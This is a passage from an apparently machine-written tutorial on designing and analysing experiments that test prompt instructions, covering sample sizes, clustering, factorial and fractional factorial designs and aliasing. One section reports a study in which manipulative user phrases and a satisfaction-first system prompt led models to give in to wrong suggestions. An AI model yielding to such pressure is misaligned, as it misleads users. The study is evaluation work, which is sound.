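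If there is no pilot, Wang suggests estimating V as roughly p(1 − p) for a paired comparison with one response each, where p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 80% gives 0.16, so detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,400 items. The rule comes from comparisons between models on tests with right and wrong answers, so it is only a starting point for comparing prompts. Miller's worked example gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The correlation assumed in that example actually gives a variance of 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the number to about 730 questions but leaves the order of magnitude unchanged.

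### Responses that are not independent

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Coding agents often break this assumption, because one session can produce many functions that share a task, a context and the model's earlier choices. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with an instruction to begin every function with a certain comment, then checked 16,050 functions. Compliance ranged from 45% on one coding task to 84% on another, so functions from the same session were more alike in whether they complied than functions from different sessions.

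The evidence looked stronger when the analysis counted functions rather than sessions. Splitting the instructions over several nested files appeared to lower compliance from 67.7% to 61.7%. A test that treated every function as independent gave a p-value of 0.053 for this difference, close to the usual threshold. A test on session averages gave 0.20, but it compared all three file layouts at once, so the two p-values are only roughly comparable. A model of individual functions that allowed for shared sessions and tasks gave 0.19 for the same three-way comparison. The 0.053 is lower mostly because that test treated about 500 functions per layout as independent trials when there were only 50 sessions.

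The usual correction is the *design effect*, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation between two responses from the same group. It is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if the responses were independent. With ten functions per session and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 500 functions carry about as much information as 135 independent ones.

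Test items can form groups in the same way. A developer might create 100 items by writing ten complaints about parcels and rewording each one ten times. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such grouping on scores, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

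Other groupings matter much less. Programming tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only 0.037 in Qiu's data, though 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Standard corrections estimate the correlation from the test itself and fail when there are few groups. When all 40 tasks came from one project, a method that resampled whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because it had only one project to resample. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation beforehand, using earlier results or a pilot with at least 15 sources.

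These figures describe the score of one system. In a paired comparison, similar scores within a group matter only if the *differences* between prompts are also similar. Pairing removes the difficulty that reworded complaints share, so the problem is probably smaller for prompt tests, unless the instruction's effect depends on the kind of complaint. If A harms only replies about refunds, ten rewordings of one refund complaint provide little more information than one.

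### Rates near 0% or 100%, and small tests

Pass-or-fail responses vary most when the pass rate is near 50% and least when it is near 0% or 100%. Fewer responses are therefore required near those extremes according to the sample-size formula, but the usual error bars become misleading there. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent responses approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor for small tests or extreme pass rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these error bars are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred items.

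The usual formula for the standard error is misleading when a test has no failures. If the shop tries K on 50 messages that mention self-harm and gets 50 suitable replies, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if K could never fail. The Wilson interval, which remains usable at extreme rates, puts the upper limit for the failure rate at 7.1%. The shop would need about 380 suitable replies in a row to bring that limit below 1%.

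McMillan used this interval for sessions without any instruction file, in which none of 524 functions contained the special comment, and obtained an upper limit of 0.73%. This limit again treats the functions as independent. Counting each of the 50 sessions as a single observation would raise it to 7.1%, and a fair figure lies somewhere between the two. The choice hardly matters here because compliance with the instruction was above 60%.

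For a paired test with one response per item and prompt, an exact alternative is the *sign test*, which uses only the items whose outcomes differ between the two prompts. In the earlier example, the assistant solved 80 of 100 items with the complete prompt and 83 without A. Suppose it solved nine items only with A and twelve only without it. If A made no difference, each of these 21 items would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 would occur about 66% of the time. The sign test does not rely on a bell curve and works for any number of items, although it has little power when there are very few.

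Another option is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each item's rate partly from its own responses and partly from the other items. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses one to decide when a test has enough data, with extra caution at success rates below 1%, where a single success can matter a lot.

Choosing the right items can reduce the number of responses needed more than any method of analysis can. At a pass rate of 80%, detecting K's overall effect of 0.038 points on ordinary traffic would take about 17 million responses per prompt. Detecting its 38-point effect on messages that mention self-harm would take only about 15 per prompt, according to the formula. The formula's approximation is unreliable with so few responses, but 50 would be ample.

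### Errors by the grader

Random grading mistakes make effects look smaller. Suppose a grader passes 94% of good replies and 6% of bad ones. A true drop of 3 points then appears as a drop of 3 × (0.94 − 0.06) = 2.64 points. The measured pass rate also moves from 80% to about 76%, where pass/fail results vary more. Together these changes raise the unpaired sample size needed from about 2,800 responses per prompt to about 4,100. If the grader's error rates are known and equal for both prompts, dividing the measured effect by 0.88 recovers the true effect.

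Bias does more damage because it can create an apparent effect where none exists. For example, E ("Cite the relevant policy page") might make the assistant add a citation to every reply without solving any more problems. A model grading the replies might pass 98% of the good replies that have a citation but only 94% of those that don't. If 80% of replies were good under both prompts, E would seem to raise the success rate by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 percentage points. Collecting more responses would only make this false result look more certain.

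A grader's overall agreement with people does not show whether it treats replies from two prompts differently. Mu and colleagues' figure of 94% agreement on 134 outputs also has a 95% interval of about 89% to 97%. To detect a gap between 94% and 98% agreement with 80% power, people would have to judge roughly 370 good replies from each prompt. They should not know which prompt produced each reply, and the shop should calculate the grader's error rate for each prompt and compare the two. A quicker check is to remove the citations from a sample of replies and grade them again. If the verdicts change even though the solutions have not, the grader is rewarding the citation itself.

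## Full factorial designs and interactions between instructions

Testing whether one instruction changes the shop assistant's success rate by 3 points takes 5,600 responses, 2,800 for each of two prompts. Testing eleven instructions in separate experiments would take 61,600 responses and would not measure how the instructions affect one another.

The shop could save almost half of these by testing the complete prompt once and comparing it with eleven versions that each lack one instruction. This is a *one-factor-at-a-time* design. A *factor* is anything the experimenter varies on purpose, here an instruction that is either present or absent. A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the factors, which means 2ᵏ combinations for k instructions. A one-factor-at-a-time design covers only k + 1 of them (Flandre, Daumas and Giabbanelli, 2026, *On the variability of generative artificial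 intelligence methods in conceptual modeling*), or 12 of 2,048 for the shop's prompt.

### Three instructions in eight runs

Suppose the shop suspects that A ("Keep replies under 100 words") leaves too little room for E ("Cite the relevant policy page") and I ("Recheck calculations"). It keeps the other eight instructions in every version and tests all eight combinations of these three. In the table, +1 means the instruction is present and −1 means it is absent.

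| Run | A | E | I | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 74% |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 77% |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 83% |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 76% |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 77% |
| 7 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 79% |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 80% |

Run 8 uses the complete prompt and run 4 uses the prompt without A, with the same scores as before. The percentages have no random error, to keep the arithmetic simple.

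The main effect of A is the average of the four runs with A minus the average of the four runs without it, or 78 − 78.5 = −0.5 points. The same calculation gives +2 for E and +4.5 for I.

The interaction between A and I measures how much the effect of A depends on I. When I is present, A lowers the average score from 81.5% to 79.5%, an effect of −2 points. When I is absent, A raises it from 75.5% to 76.5%, an effect of +1. The difference between these effects is −3, and by convention the interaction is half of that, −1.5. A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply the signs of A and I in each run, then subtract the average score of the runs where the product is −1 from the average of the runs where it is +1. Statisticians call this difference a *contrast*. The contrast for A and E is −1, and the one for E and I is 0. The three-way contrast, which uses the product of all three signs,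 is also 0, so the interaction between A and I is the same with or without E.

These contrasts give the effect of A in any version of the prompt. In the complete prompt, the effect is the main effect plus the interactions, −0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = −3 points. With E and I both absent, the interactions change sign, and the effect is −0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = +2 points. The main effect of −0.5 is an average of effects that range from −3 to +2, so its small size doesn't mean that A hardly matters.

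Removing one line at a time from the complete prompt would give effects of −3 for A, +1 for E and +3 for I. These numbers are correct, but they could mislead a maintainer who wants to make several changes, because E adds only 1 point when A is present but 3 points once A is removed.

### Why a factorial needs fewer responses

Suppose the experimenter collects N independent responses in total, each with variance σ². In a one-factor-at-a-time design with equal groups, each of the k + 1 versions gets N/(k + 1) responses, so its average has variance σ²(k + 1)/N. Each estimated effect is the difference between two of these averages, so it has variance 2σ²(k + 1)/N.

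In a full factorial, every response counts toward the estimate of every instruction's main effect, because half of the N responses come from versions with that instruction and half from versions without it. The variance of each estimate is therefore σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, however many instructions there are. A design that changes one of k instructions at a time, and splits N responses equally among its k + 1 versions, has a variance (k + 1)/2 times as large, so for eleven instructions the factorial is six times as efficient.

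In the one-factor-at-a-time design, the complete prompt should get more responses than each other version, because all eleven comparisons use it. If the complete prompt gets b responses and each of the k other versions gets n, the variance of an effect is σ²(1/b + 1/n). For a fixed total of N responses, this is smallest when b = n√k, which gives σ²(1 + √k)²/N. With eleven instructions, b should be 3.3 times n, and the factorial design is then about 4.7 times as efficient as this one.

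| Design for eleven instructions | Variance of an effect | Responses needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate experiments | 44σ²/N | 61,600 |
| One factor at a time, equal groups | 24σ²/N | 33,600 |
| One factor at a time, larger baseline | 18.6σ²/N | 26,100 |
| Full factorial | 4σ²/N | 5,600 |

Medical researchers also use factorial designs because they need fewer participants. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, the plan for a trial of five kinds of support for people with HIV, calculates that a factorial design would need 512 participants, while five separate experiments would need 2,560.

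The effect of A is estimated by comparing the 2,800 responses with A to the 2,800 without it, so the experiment doesn't need many responses per version. Spread over 2,048 versions, 5,600 responses come to fewer than three each. CADIO, a center that promotes factorial experiments in health research, explains that the worry that this is too few comes from thinking of a factorial as a trial with a great many arms. Preparing the versions is also much easier than in a field trial, since a short script can assemble 2,048 prompts.

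The gain in efficiency matters only if the main effect is useful. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* gives the absence of substantial interaction as one condition for answering several questions with little increase in sample size. A precise estimate of −0.5 for A's main effect would not help a maintainer who needs to know that removing A from the complete prompt gains 3 points.

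### When removing one line at a time is the better test

According to *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009), the choice of design depends partly on whether the research question is about main effects or *simple effects*. A simple effect is the effect of one factor while the others stay at stated levels. The leave-one-out effect is a simple effect, and it is still the right one to measure when deciding about one line in a fixed prompt. To measure it for A, the shop can split N responses equally between the prompts with and without A. The estimate then has a variance of 4σ²/N, the same as in the factorial, and requires no assumption about interactions.

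One-factor-at-a-time testing can also be better for estimating all eleven leave-one-out effects together. To get the leave-one-out effect of A from a factorial, the experimenter has to add A's main effect and all its interactions. If instructions interact only in pairs, this sum has eleven contrasts, each with variance 4σ²/N, so its variance is 44σ²/N. The variance is 24σ²/N in the one-factor-at-a-time design, or 18.6σ²/N with a larger baseline. If instructions may also interact in threes, fours and so on, the experimenter can use only the factorial's responses to the complete prompt and to the prompt without A, which would be five or six responses out of 5,600.

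Daniel (1973) considered one-at-a-time experiments efficient when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but warned that interactions can bias the estimates. This bias is a problem when estimating main effects. However, a maintainer who wants to know what a line does in the complete prompt needs an estimate that includes its interactions with the other ten lines.

A developer may also care more about finding a better prompt than about measuring each line. One method is to try one change at a time, keeping each one that improves the score before trying the next. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, used data from 27 published full factorials to simulate this adaptive method and compare the improvement it achieved with that of designs that fix all the combinations in advance. They mapped the expected gain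 against the amount of random error and the strength of the interactions. Random error is a serious obstacle for prompts. With 100 responses per version, a 3-point improvement is smaller than the standard error of the comparison, so a developer who kept every apparent improvement would keep many useless changes.

A compromise is to vary only the lines in doubt, as in the table of eight runs. Each main effect is then averaged over four versions that resemble the real prompt, instead of 1,024 versions that mostly don't. The shop should still compare the best-scoring version directly with the current prompt before adopting it.

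### Four kinds of interaction

Instructions can interact in at least four ways. Three of them are visible in a table of two instructions, again with invented numbers.

| Instructions | Response | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (redundancy) | Reply under 100 words | 20% | 80% | 80% | 85% | −27.5 |
| A and E (conflict) | Policy explained correctly | 50% | 50% | 80% | 55% | −12.5 |
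| C and I (enabling) | Refund amount correct | 40% | 60% | 40% | 75% | +7.5 |

*Redundancy* means that two instructions do the same job, like the two length instructions. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) found a similar pattern among wrong examples in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They asked two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". They tested every subset of ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, with each of seven short instruction texts and with none, placing this material before the question in 8,192 different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the next token was "5", relative to its probability after the question alone.

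The wrong sums lowered this probability, but two together usually lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects. For GPT-OSS, a selection procedure kept nine interactions between pairs of wrong sums, and seven were in this direction. For Mistral, the paper reports 11 of 14, which can't be right because five wrong sums form only ten pairs, but the three Mistral pairs it lists are all in this direction. Main effects alone explained about three quarters of the variance in both models, so adding up the separate effects was a fair approximation in this experiment. However, the experiment used only one arithmetic question, and the seven instruction texts never appeared together, so it didn't test interactions between instructions.

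*Conflict* means that one instruction prevents another from working. In the table, E raises the share of correct explanations by 30 points without the word limit but by only 5 with it, because the explanation no longer fits. The conflicting lines about documentation and comments that Anthropic found in Claude Code requests are probably another example. Redundancy and conflict both give a negative interaction, so the shop has to look at the four averages to tell them apart. It can delete either A or B and lose little, but it has to choose between A and E or rewrite one of them, perhaps by exempting policy explanations from the word limit.

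*Enabling* means that one instruction works only if another is present. If the assistant never asks for the order number (C), it doesn't have the price, so rechecking its calculation (I) can't correct the refund. A developer who tried I in a prompt without C would see no benefit and might give up on it. In a prompt with both, removing I loses 15 points and removing C loses 35. These losses add up to 50 points, but the two instructions together gain only 35, because both losses include the 15 points that require both instructions.

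The fourth kind is *dilution*, in which every additional instruction slightly weakens the others, whatever it says. Suppose D ("Never promise a refund") prevents improper promises in 30% of replies when it is the only instruction, and each of the other ten instructions lowers this effect by 1 point, leaving 20 points in the complete prompt. A search for interacting pairs would almost certainly miss this, because detecting a 1-point drop in D's effect when one particular instruction is present takes about 200,000 responses at a success rate of around 80%. If the shop treats the other ten as a single factor, all present or all absent, the difference is 10 points and about 2,000 responses are enough. To check whether the cause is the number of instructions or just the amount of text, the shop could replace the ten with neutral text of the same length.

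### Percentages and log-odds

Whether two instructions interact can depend on how the experimenter measures the effect. The *odds* of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 80% gives odds of 4. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Many analyses of pass-or-fail responses use log-odds because, unlike percentages, they have no upper or lower limit.

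Suppose 50% of the assistant's replies avoid improper refund promises with neither instruction D nor E in the prompt. Adding either one alone raises this to 80%, and adding both raises it to 94%.

| | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Without D | 50% (odds 1) | 80% (odds 4) |
| With D | 80% (odds 4) | 94% (odds 16) |

In percentages, D adds 30 points without E and only 14 with it, which looks like partial redundancy. But D multiplies the odds by 4 in both cases, so it adds the same amount on the log-odds scale and there is no interaction on that scale. The percentages show an interaction because they can't exceed 100%, and if the two effects simply added, the success rate with both instructions would be 50 + 30 + 30 = 110%. An interaction can also appear on the log-odds scale but not in percentages. If an instruction raises one success rate from 80% to 85% and another from 90% to 95%,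 it adds 5 points each time, but it multiplies the odds by 1.4 in the first case and by 2.1 in the second.

Some interactions appear on both scales. Instruction A multiplies the odds of a short reply by 16 without B but by only 1.4 with B, so the two are redundant on either scale. An interaction also appears on both scales whenever an instruction helps in one version of the prompt and harms in another, because changing the scale cannot turn an improvement into a loss.

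The shop should use percentages to decide which instructions to keep, since it cares about the number of customers it helps. Log-odds are more informative about whether one instruction interferes with another, especially when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

### Too many interactions to test

Eleven instructions form 55 pairs and 165 triples. Twenty instructions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a full factorial would have more than a million versions.

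Each interaction is also harder to detect than a main effect. To find out whether A's effect differs by 3 points depending on I, the shop has to estimate A's effect twice, each time from half of the responses, and then subtract. This takes 22,400 responses, four times as many as detecting a 3-point main effect. Detecting a 1.5-point difference takes 89,600, sixteen times as many as the 3-point main effect.

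It is usually best to name a few plausible interactions in advance. A careful reader of the shop prompt could list A with B, A with E, A with I, and C with I. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of lecture notes, similarly recommends deciding beforehand which interactions to include whenever background knowledge allows. According to the notes, the common practice of testing for an interaction and dropping it from the analysis if it isn't significant makes the remaining estimates look more precise than they are.

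In an early full factorial experiment, *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested every combination of ten factors in a prompting setup, including the model, the wording of the instruction, and the number and type of worked examples. They ran each of the 1,536 resulting setups on the same 600 questions about whether a text supports a claim, which produced about 920,000 answers. They note that the number of answers grows exponentially with the number of factors.

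The models were LLaMA and Alpaca, which are long out of date, and the large ones' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67% depending on the setup. The instruction's wording had the largest effect and interacted with many other factors. That effect was large partly because Weber and colleagues first tried 15 wordings on the same dataset, then compared the two best with the two worst. The number of worked examples had few or no significant interactions, which they took as a sign that its small benefit is reliable. But some interactions may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

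Flandre and colleagues looked for interactions in more recent models. They asked models to link pairs of diagrams that show causes and effects, and varied five parts of the prompt: an explanation, an example, a counterexample and two choices of data format. With DeepSeek v3, the interaction between the two format choices accounted for 30% of the variance in the share of suggested links that were correct, compared with 20% for version 3.1.

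Each prompt was run five times, but more than 99% of the repeated outputs were identical, so the repeats added almost no information. They also can't show whether the interaction would persist if the prompt were slightly reworded. A different method generated links in several steps. Its repeated outputs almost never matched, and random variation accounted for up to 96% of the variance in its results.

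### Manipulative messages under two system prompts

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a 2 × 2⁴ design with 32 combinations. The first factor was the system prompt. One version told the model to put accuracy first, even if it had to disagree with the user, and the other told it to put the user's satisfaction first. The other four factors were manipulative phrases in the user's message, each present or absent. One demanded obedience, one insulted the model's competence, one made future approval depend on the answer, and one told the model to accept the user's version of reality.

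Six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and three smaller Qwen3 models) answered multiple-choice questions from two sets with about 30,000 items in total. One outcome measured was whether the answer was correct. The other was whether the model gave in when the user's message suggested a wrong answer, as judged by a second model.

The system prompt that put satisfaction first lowered accuracy in all six models. The published coefficients are in log-odds, with the two levels of each factor coded as −1 and +1, so the full change is twice the coefficient. For GPT-5 the coefficient is −1.96, so the odds of a correct answer were about 50 times lower. That would take a model from 90% accuracy to about 15%. Replies with no valid choice counted as wrong, so they may account for part of the drop.

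The interactions are more surprising. The next table shows how telling the model to accept the user's reality changed the odds of giving in to the wrong suggestion, as calculated from the coefficients.

| Model | Main effect (coefficient) | Interaction with system prompt (coefficient) | Odds multiplied by, accuracy first | Odds multiplied by, satisfaction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 | −0.54 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
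| Qwen3-Max | +0.25 | −0.57 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.63 | +0.04 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The phrase made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more likely to give in under one system prompt and less likely under the other. Its main effect on this model is close to zero and not significant, so an analysis of main effects alone would have missed both changes. Qwen3-Max reacted in the same way, but the phrase had nearly the same effect on Qwen3-32B under both prompts. Because the effect changes direction in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the choice of scale can't explain the interaction in those models.

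An and colleagues fitted only the four interactions between the system prompt and each phrase. They didn't estimate the six interactions between pairs of phrases, although their 32 combinations would have allowed it, so it remains unknown whether an insult, for example, adds anything to a demand for obedience. Each factor had only one wording. Every system prompt contained one of two alternative texts, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding either text to a longer prompt.

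The results are also less precise than expected from 30,000 items. Gemini's accuracy coefficient for the system prompt is −0.58 and significant only at the 5% level, which implies a standard error above 0.2. With that many items, the standard error should be well below 0.05, so at least some of the models probably answered only a sample of the questions.

### Format, persona and urgency

In their 3 × 3 × 3 experiment, Jadhav and colleagues combined three output formats (free, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior Python developer) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for care, or an emergency with the user's job at risk). Five OpenAI models each answered 164 programming problems once under each of the 27 prompts, for a total of 22,140 answers.

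Each interaction is the actual score minus the sum of the bare prompt's score and the three effects measured in isolation. This calculation uses only five of the 27 prompts and mixes the three pairwise interactions with the three-way interaction. The largest value, −12.2 points for GPT-4o-mini, breaks down as follows.

| GPT-4o-mini | Problems solved out of 164 |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 121 |
| Change from JSON alone | +9 |
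| Change from moderate urgency alone | +14 |
| Change from expert persona alone | −4 |
| Predicted for all three | 140 |
| Actual for all three | 120 |

The model solved only one problem fewer with the combination than with the bare prompt, so the 12.2-point shortfall comes mostly from losing the gains that the JSON and urgency instructions had each brought separately. The 100% limit on accuracy doesn't explain the shortfall, because adding the effects in log-odds, which accounts for that limit, still predicts 84.8%, compared with 85.4% from adding percentage points.

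Chance may explain part of the shortfall. The prediction is the sum of the three single-constraint scores minus twice the bare prompt's score, so any error in the bare score counts double. If that score was 3 points too low by chance, all eight interactions for the model would look 6 points worse than they are. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the bare prompt, compared with an average of 78.5% over all 27 prompts. Jadhav and colleagues' finding that all eight combinations fell short of their predictions is therefore only weak evidence of interactions between the constraints.

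They tested differences between pairs of prompts for significance, not the interactions. The clearest difference for this model (p = 0.004) is between the best single constraint and the worst combination of three. A pair chosen because its scores are far apart will often look significant by chance. The odds ratios from these tests imply that about one problem in six changed between pass and fail when the prompt changed. If the changes were independent, the standard error of one interaction is about 6 points. The interaction of −12.2 points is then about two standard errors from zero, and it is the largest of 32 interactions across four models.

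Jadhav and colleagues left the fifth model, o3-mini, out of this analysis. It solved 59.8% of the problems with the bare prompt and between 77% and 92% with every other prompt, so adding the separate effects together gave scores above 100%. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent shortfall, which they attribute to the models' training in following instructions. That is plausible, but two models from each family are limited evidence.

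The main effects make better use of the data because each draws on all 27 prompts. Averaged over the nine combinations of persona and urgency, JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.1% to 75.4%. At the same one-in-six rate, this 2.7-point drop has a standard error of about 1 point. When added to the bare prompt, JSON appeared to raise the score by 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 3. A developer who had run only that test would probably have concluded that JSON helped.

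## Fractional factorial designs

Seven instructions have 128 combinations, but an experimenter can estimate all seven main effects from eight of them. A *fractional factorial design* tests a subset of the combinations, chosen so that the main effects of the other instructions cancel out when the experimenter compares prompts with and without a given instruction. But some interactions don't cancel, and they can make a useless instruction look important or hide the effect of a useful one.

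### Seven instructions in eight runs

Suppose the shop wants to test instructions A to G, while H to K stay in every version. It starts with eight runs, one for each combination of A, B and C. It then needs a rule, called a *generator*, for each of the other four instructions to determine which runs include it. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) uses four generators, which in the shop's labels are D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. D = AB means that the sign of D in each run is the product of the signs of A and B, so D is present when A and B are both present or both absent.

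| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | F = BC | G = ABC | Replies under 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 20% |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 80% |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 80% |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85% |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 20% |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 80% |
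| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 80% |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 85% |

The last column uses the earlier figures for the two length instructions, A and B, and assumes that no other instruction affects length. The four runs with A average 82.5% and the four without it average 50%, which gives the correct main effect of 32.5 points. Each of the other six instructions is present in two of the runs with A and two of the runs without it, so its main effect cancels out. The same balance holds for every pair of instructions.

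### How an interaction can look like a main effect

The design also correctly estimates the effects of B (32.5 points) and of C, E, F and G (zero). D, "Never promise a refund", has no effect on length, but the four runs with it average 52.5% short replies and the four without it average 80%. That difference of −27.5 points is the interaction between A and B, which appears under D because D and the interaction have identical columns of signs.

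Statisticians call this *aliasing*. The false result would be easy to believe, since an assistant that can't promise a refund might well write more to explain why. Collecting more responses would make the −27.5 estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the aliasing. Aliasing can also hide an effect. If D raised the share of short replies by 27.5 points, its estimated effect would be zero.

The generators determine which effects are aliases of each other. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D gives I = ABD, and multiplying that by A gives A = BD. In the same way, E = AC gives A = CE. Since G = ABC and F = BC, G = AF, so A = FG. Repeating this for every instruction gives the full list of pairs.

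| Estimate for | Interactions it includes |
|---|---|
| A | BD + CE + FG |
| B | AD + CF + EG |
| C | AE + BF + DG |
| D | AB + CG + EF |
| E | AC + BG + DF |
| F | AG + BC + DE |
| G | AF + BE + CD |

Each estimate also includes twelve interactions among three or more instructions. Experimenters usually ignore these because higher-order interactions are typically less likely to be important, which JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* calls the *hierarchy principle*. Box and Hunter expect this because responses to continuous variables such as temperature are smooth, and because the levels of other factors are somewhat similar. There is less reason to expect either with sentences in a prompt. If Grok had produced hateful replies 30% of the time with all three suspect lines present and 1% of the time otherwise, the three-way interaction would have been 7.25 percentage points, as large as each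 main effect.

### Resolution and the number of runs

The *resolution* of a design describes how severe its aliasing is. It is the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I, which here is three, as in ABD.

- Resolution III: main effects are aliases of pairwise interactions, but not of each other.
- Resolution IV: main effects are clear of pairwise interactions, but some pairwise interactions are aliases of each other.
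- Resolution V: main effects and pairwise interactions are all clear of each other, but pairwise interactions are aliases of three-way interactions.

The next table gives the smallest standard fraction that reaches each grade.

| Instructions | All combinations | Resolution III | Resolution IV | Resolution V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16 | 32 | 256 |

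Most of these counts come from Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs*, and the 256 comes from Grömping's *Creating clear designs*. Grömping adds that irregular designs, which don't come from generators like these, can estimate all main effects and pairwise interactions of 15 factors in 128 runs. In other irregular designs, such as the Plackett–Burman design for eleven factors in twelve runs, each interaction slightly biases the estimates of several main effects.

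Even a resolution V design can omit the comparison a decision requires. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model, using 16 of the 32 combinations, each with one, three or all five changes. One of the changes, a gate on the attention layers, improved the model when added alone to the baseline, but made almost no difference on average over the 16 runs. The version with all five changes performed best. To find out whether it needed the gate, Sengupta would have had to test the other four changes without it, but no run had exactly four changes. Training every version a second time gave a good estimate of random variation but, as Sengupta points out, could not separate aliased effects.

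The shop's design has the same gap. Run 8 uses the complete prompt, but every other run has only three of the seven instructions, so no run tests the effect of removing a single instruction from the complete prompt.

### Eight more runs with every sign reversed

The shop can separate D from the interaction of A and B by adding eight runs that reverse every sign in the first eight. Run 9 has A, B, C and G but not D, E or F. Reversing the signs of both A and B leaves their product unchanged, but D changes sign. In the new runs, D therefore equals −AB, and the interaction shifts the estimate for D in the opposite direction.

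| Estimate for | First eight runs | Reversed eight runs | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +32.5 | +32.5 | +32.5 | 0 |
| D | −27.5 | +27.5 | 0 | −27.5 |

The average of the two estimates is the main effect, free of all pairwise interactions, so the sixteen runs together have resolution IV. Half the difference is the sum of the interactions AB, CG and EF. These runs can't separate the three, but JMP describes a *heredity principle*, by which interactions usually involve factors that also have main effects. Of these six instructions, only A and B have main effects on length, so AB is the most likely source of the difference.

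If a model update between the two batches makes all replies a little shorter, the main effects remain correct because replies are compared within each batch. But an update that changes how the model responds to one of the instructions could be mistaken for an interaction.

If the design already has resolution IV, reversing every sign doesn't help. Stat-Ease's *Foldover* recommends reversing a single factor instead, which separates all the interactions that involve it. Box and Hunter show that this also works after the eight-run design. If the shop mainly suspects the word limit (A), it can reverse only A in the second batch. It then gets clean estimates of A and of A's interaction with each of the other six instructions, but the other main effects remain mixed with interactions that don't involve A.

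### Keeping suspected pairs apart

With seven instructions in eight runs, every interaction between two instructions is aliased with a main effect, and the shop can choose only which main effect. In the table above, a conflict between A and E would appear as an effect of C ("Ask for the order number first"). If the shop keeps D in every version and tests only the other six instructions, D's column can be used to estimate AB + CG + EF without any main effect mixed in.

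The sixteen-run design sorts the 21 pairs of instructions into seven groups of three. The shop should assign its instructions to the columns so that no two pairs suspected of interacting share a group. The current labels work for two suspected pairs, AB and AE, because AB is grouped with CG and EF, and AE with BF and DG. A reader of the prompt would hardly expect the instructions in CG, for example, to interact, since they are the request for an order number and the apology.

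For nine instructions, A to I, the shop can do better with 32 runs. Its four suspected pairs were A with B, A with E, A with I, and C with I, so each includes A or I. Grömping describes a resolution IV design for nine factors with two positions where any pair that includes a factor in either position is clear of all main effects and all other pairs. Putting A and I in those positions would keep all four suspected pairs clear. The standard 32-run design for nine factors has only one such position, so the shop has to tell its software which interactions it cares about.

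A language model may also be able to produce the table. *A systematic assessment of Large Language Models* (Vazquez, Rother and Charles-Gonzalez, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently built the best possible 8-run designs, and the best 16-run designs for up to eight factors. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 were both unreliable for most larger designs. Newer models may well do better. A short script can check any table by multiplying its columns.

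### Fewer versions or fewer responses

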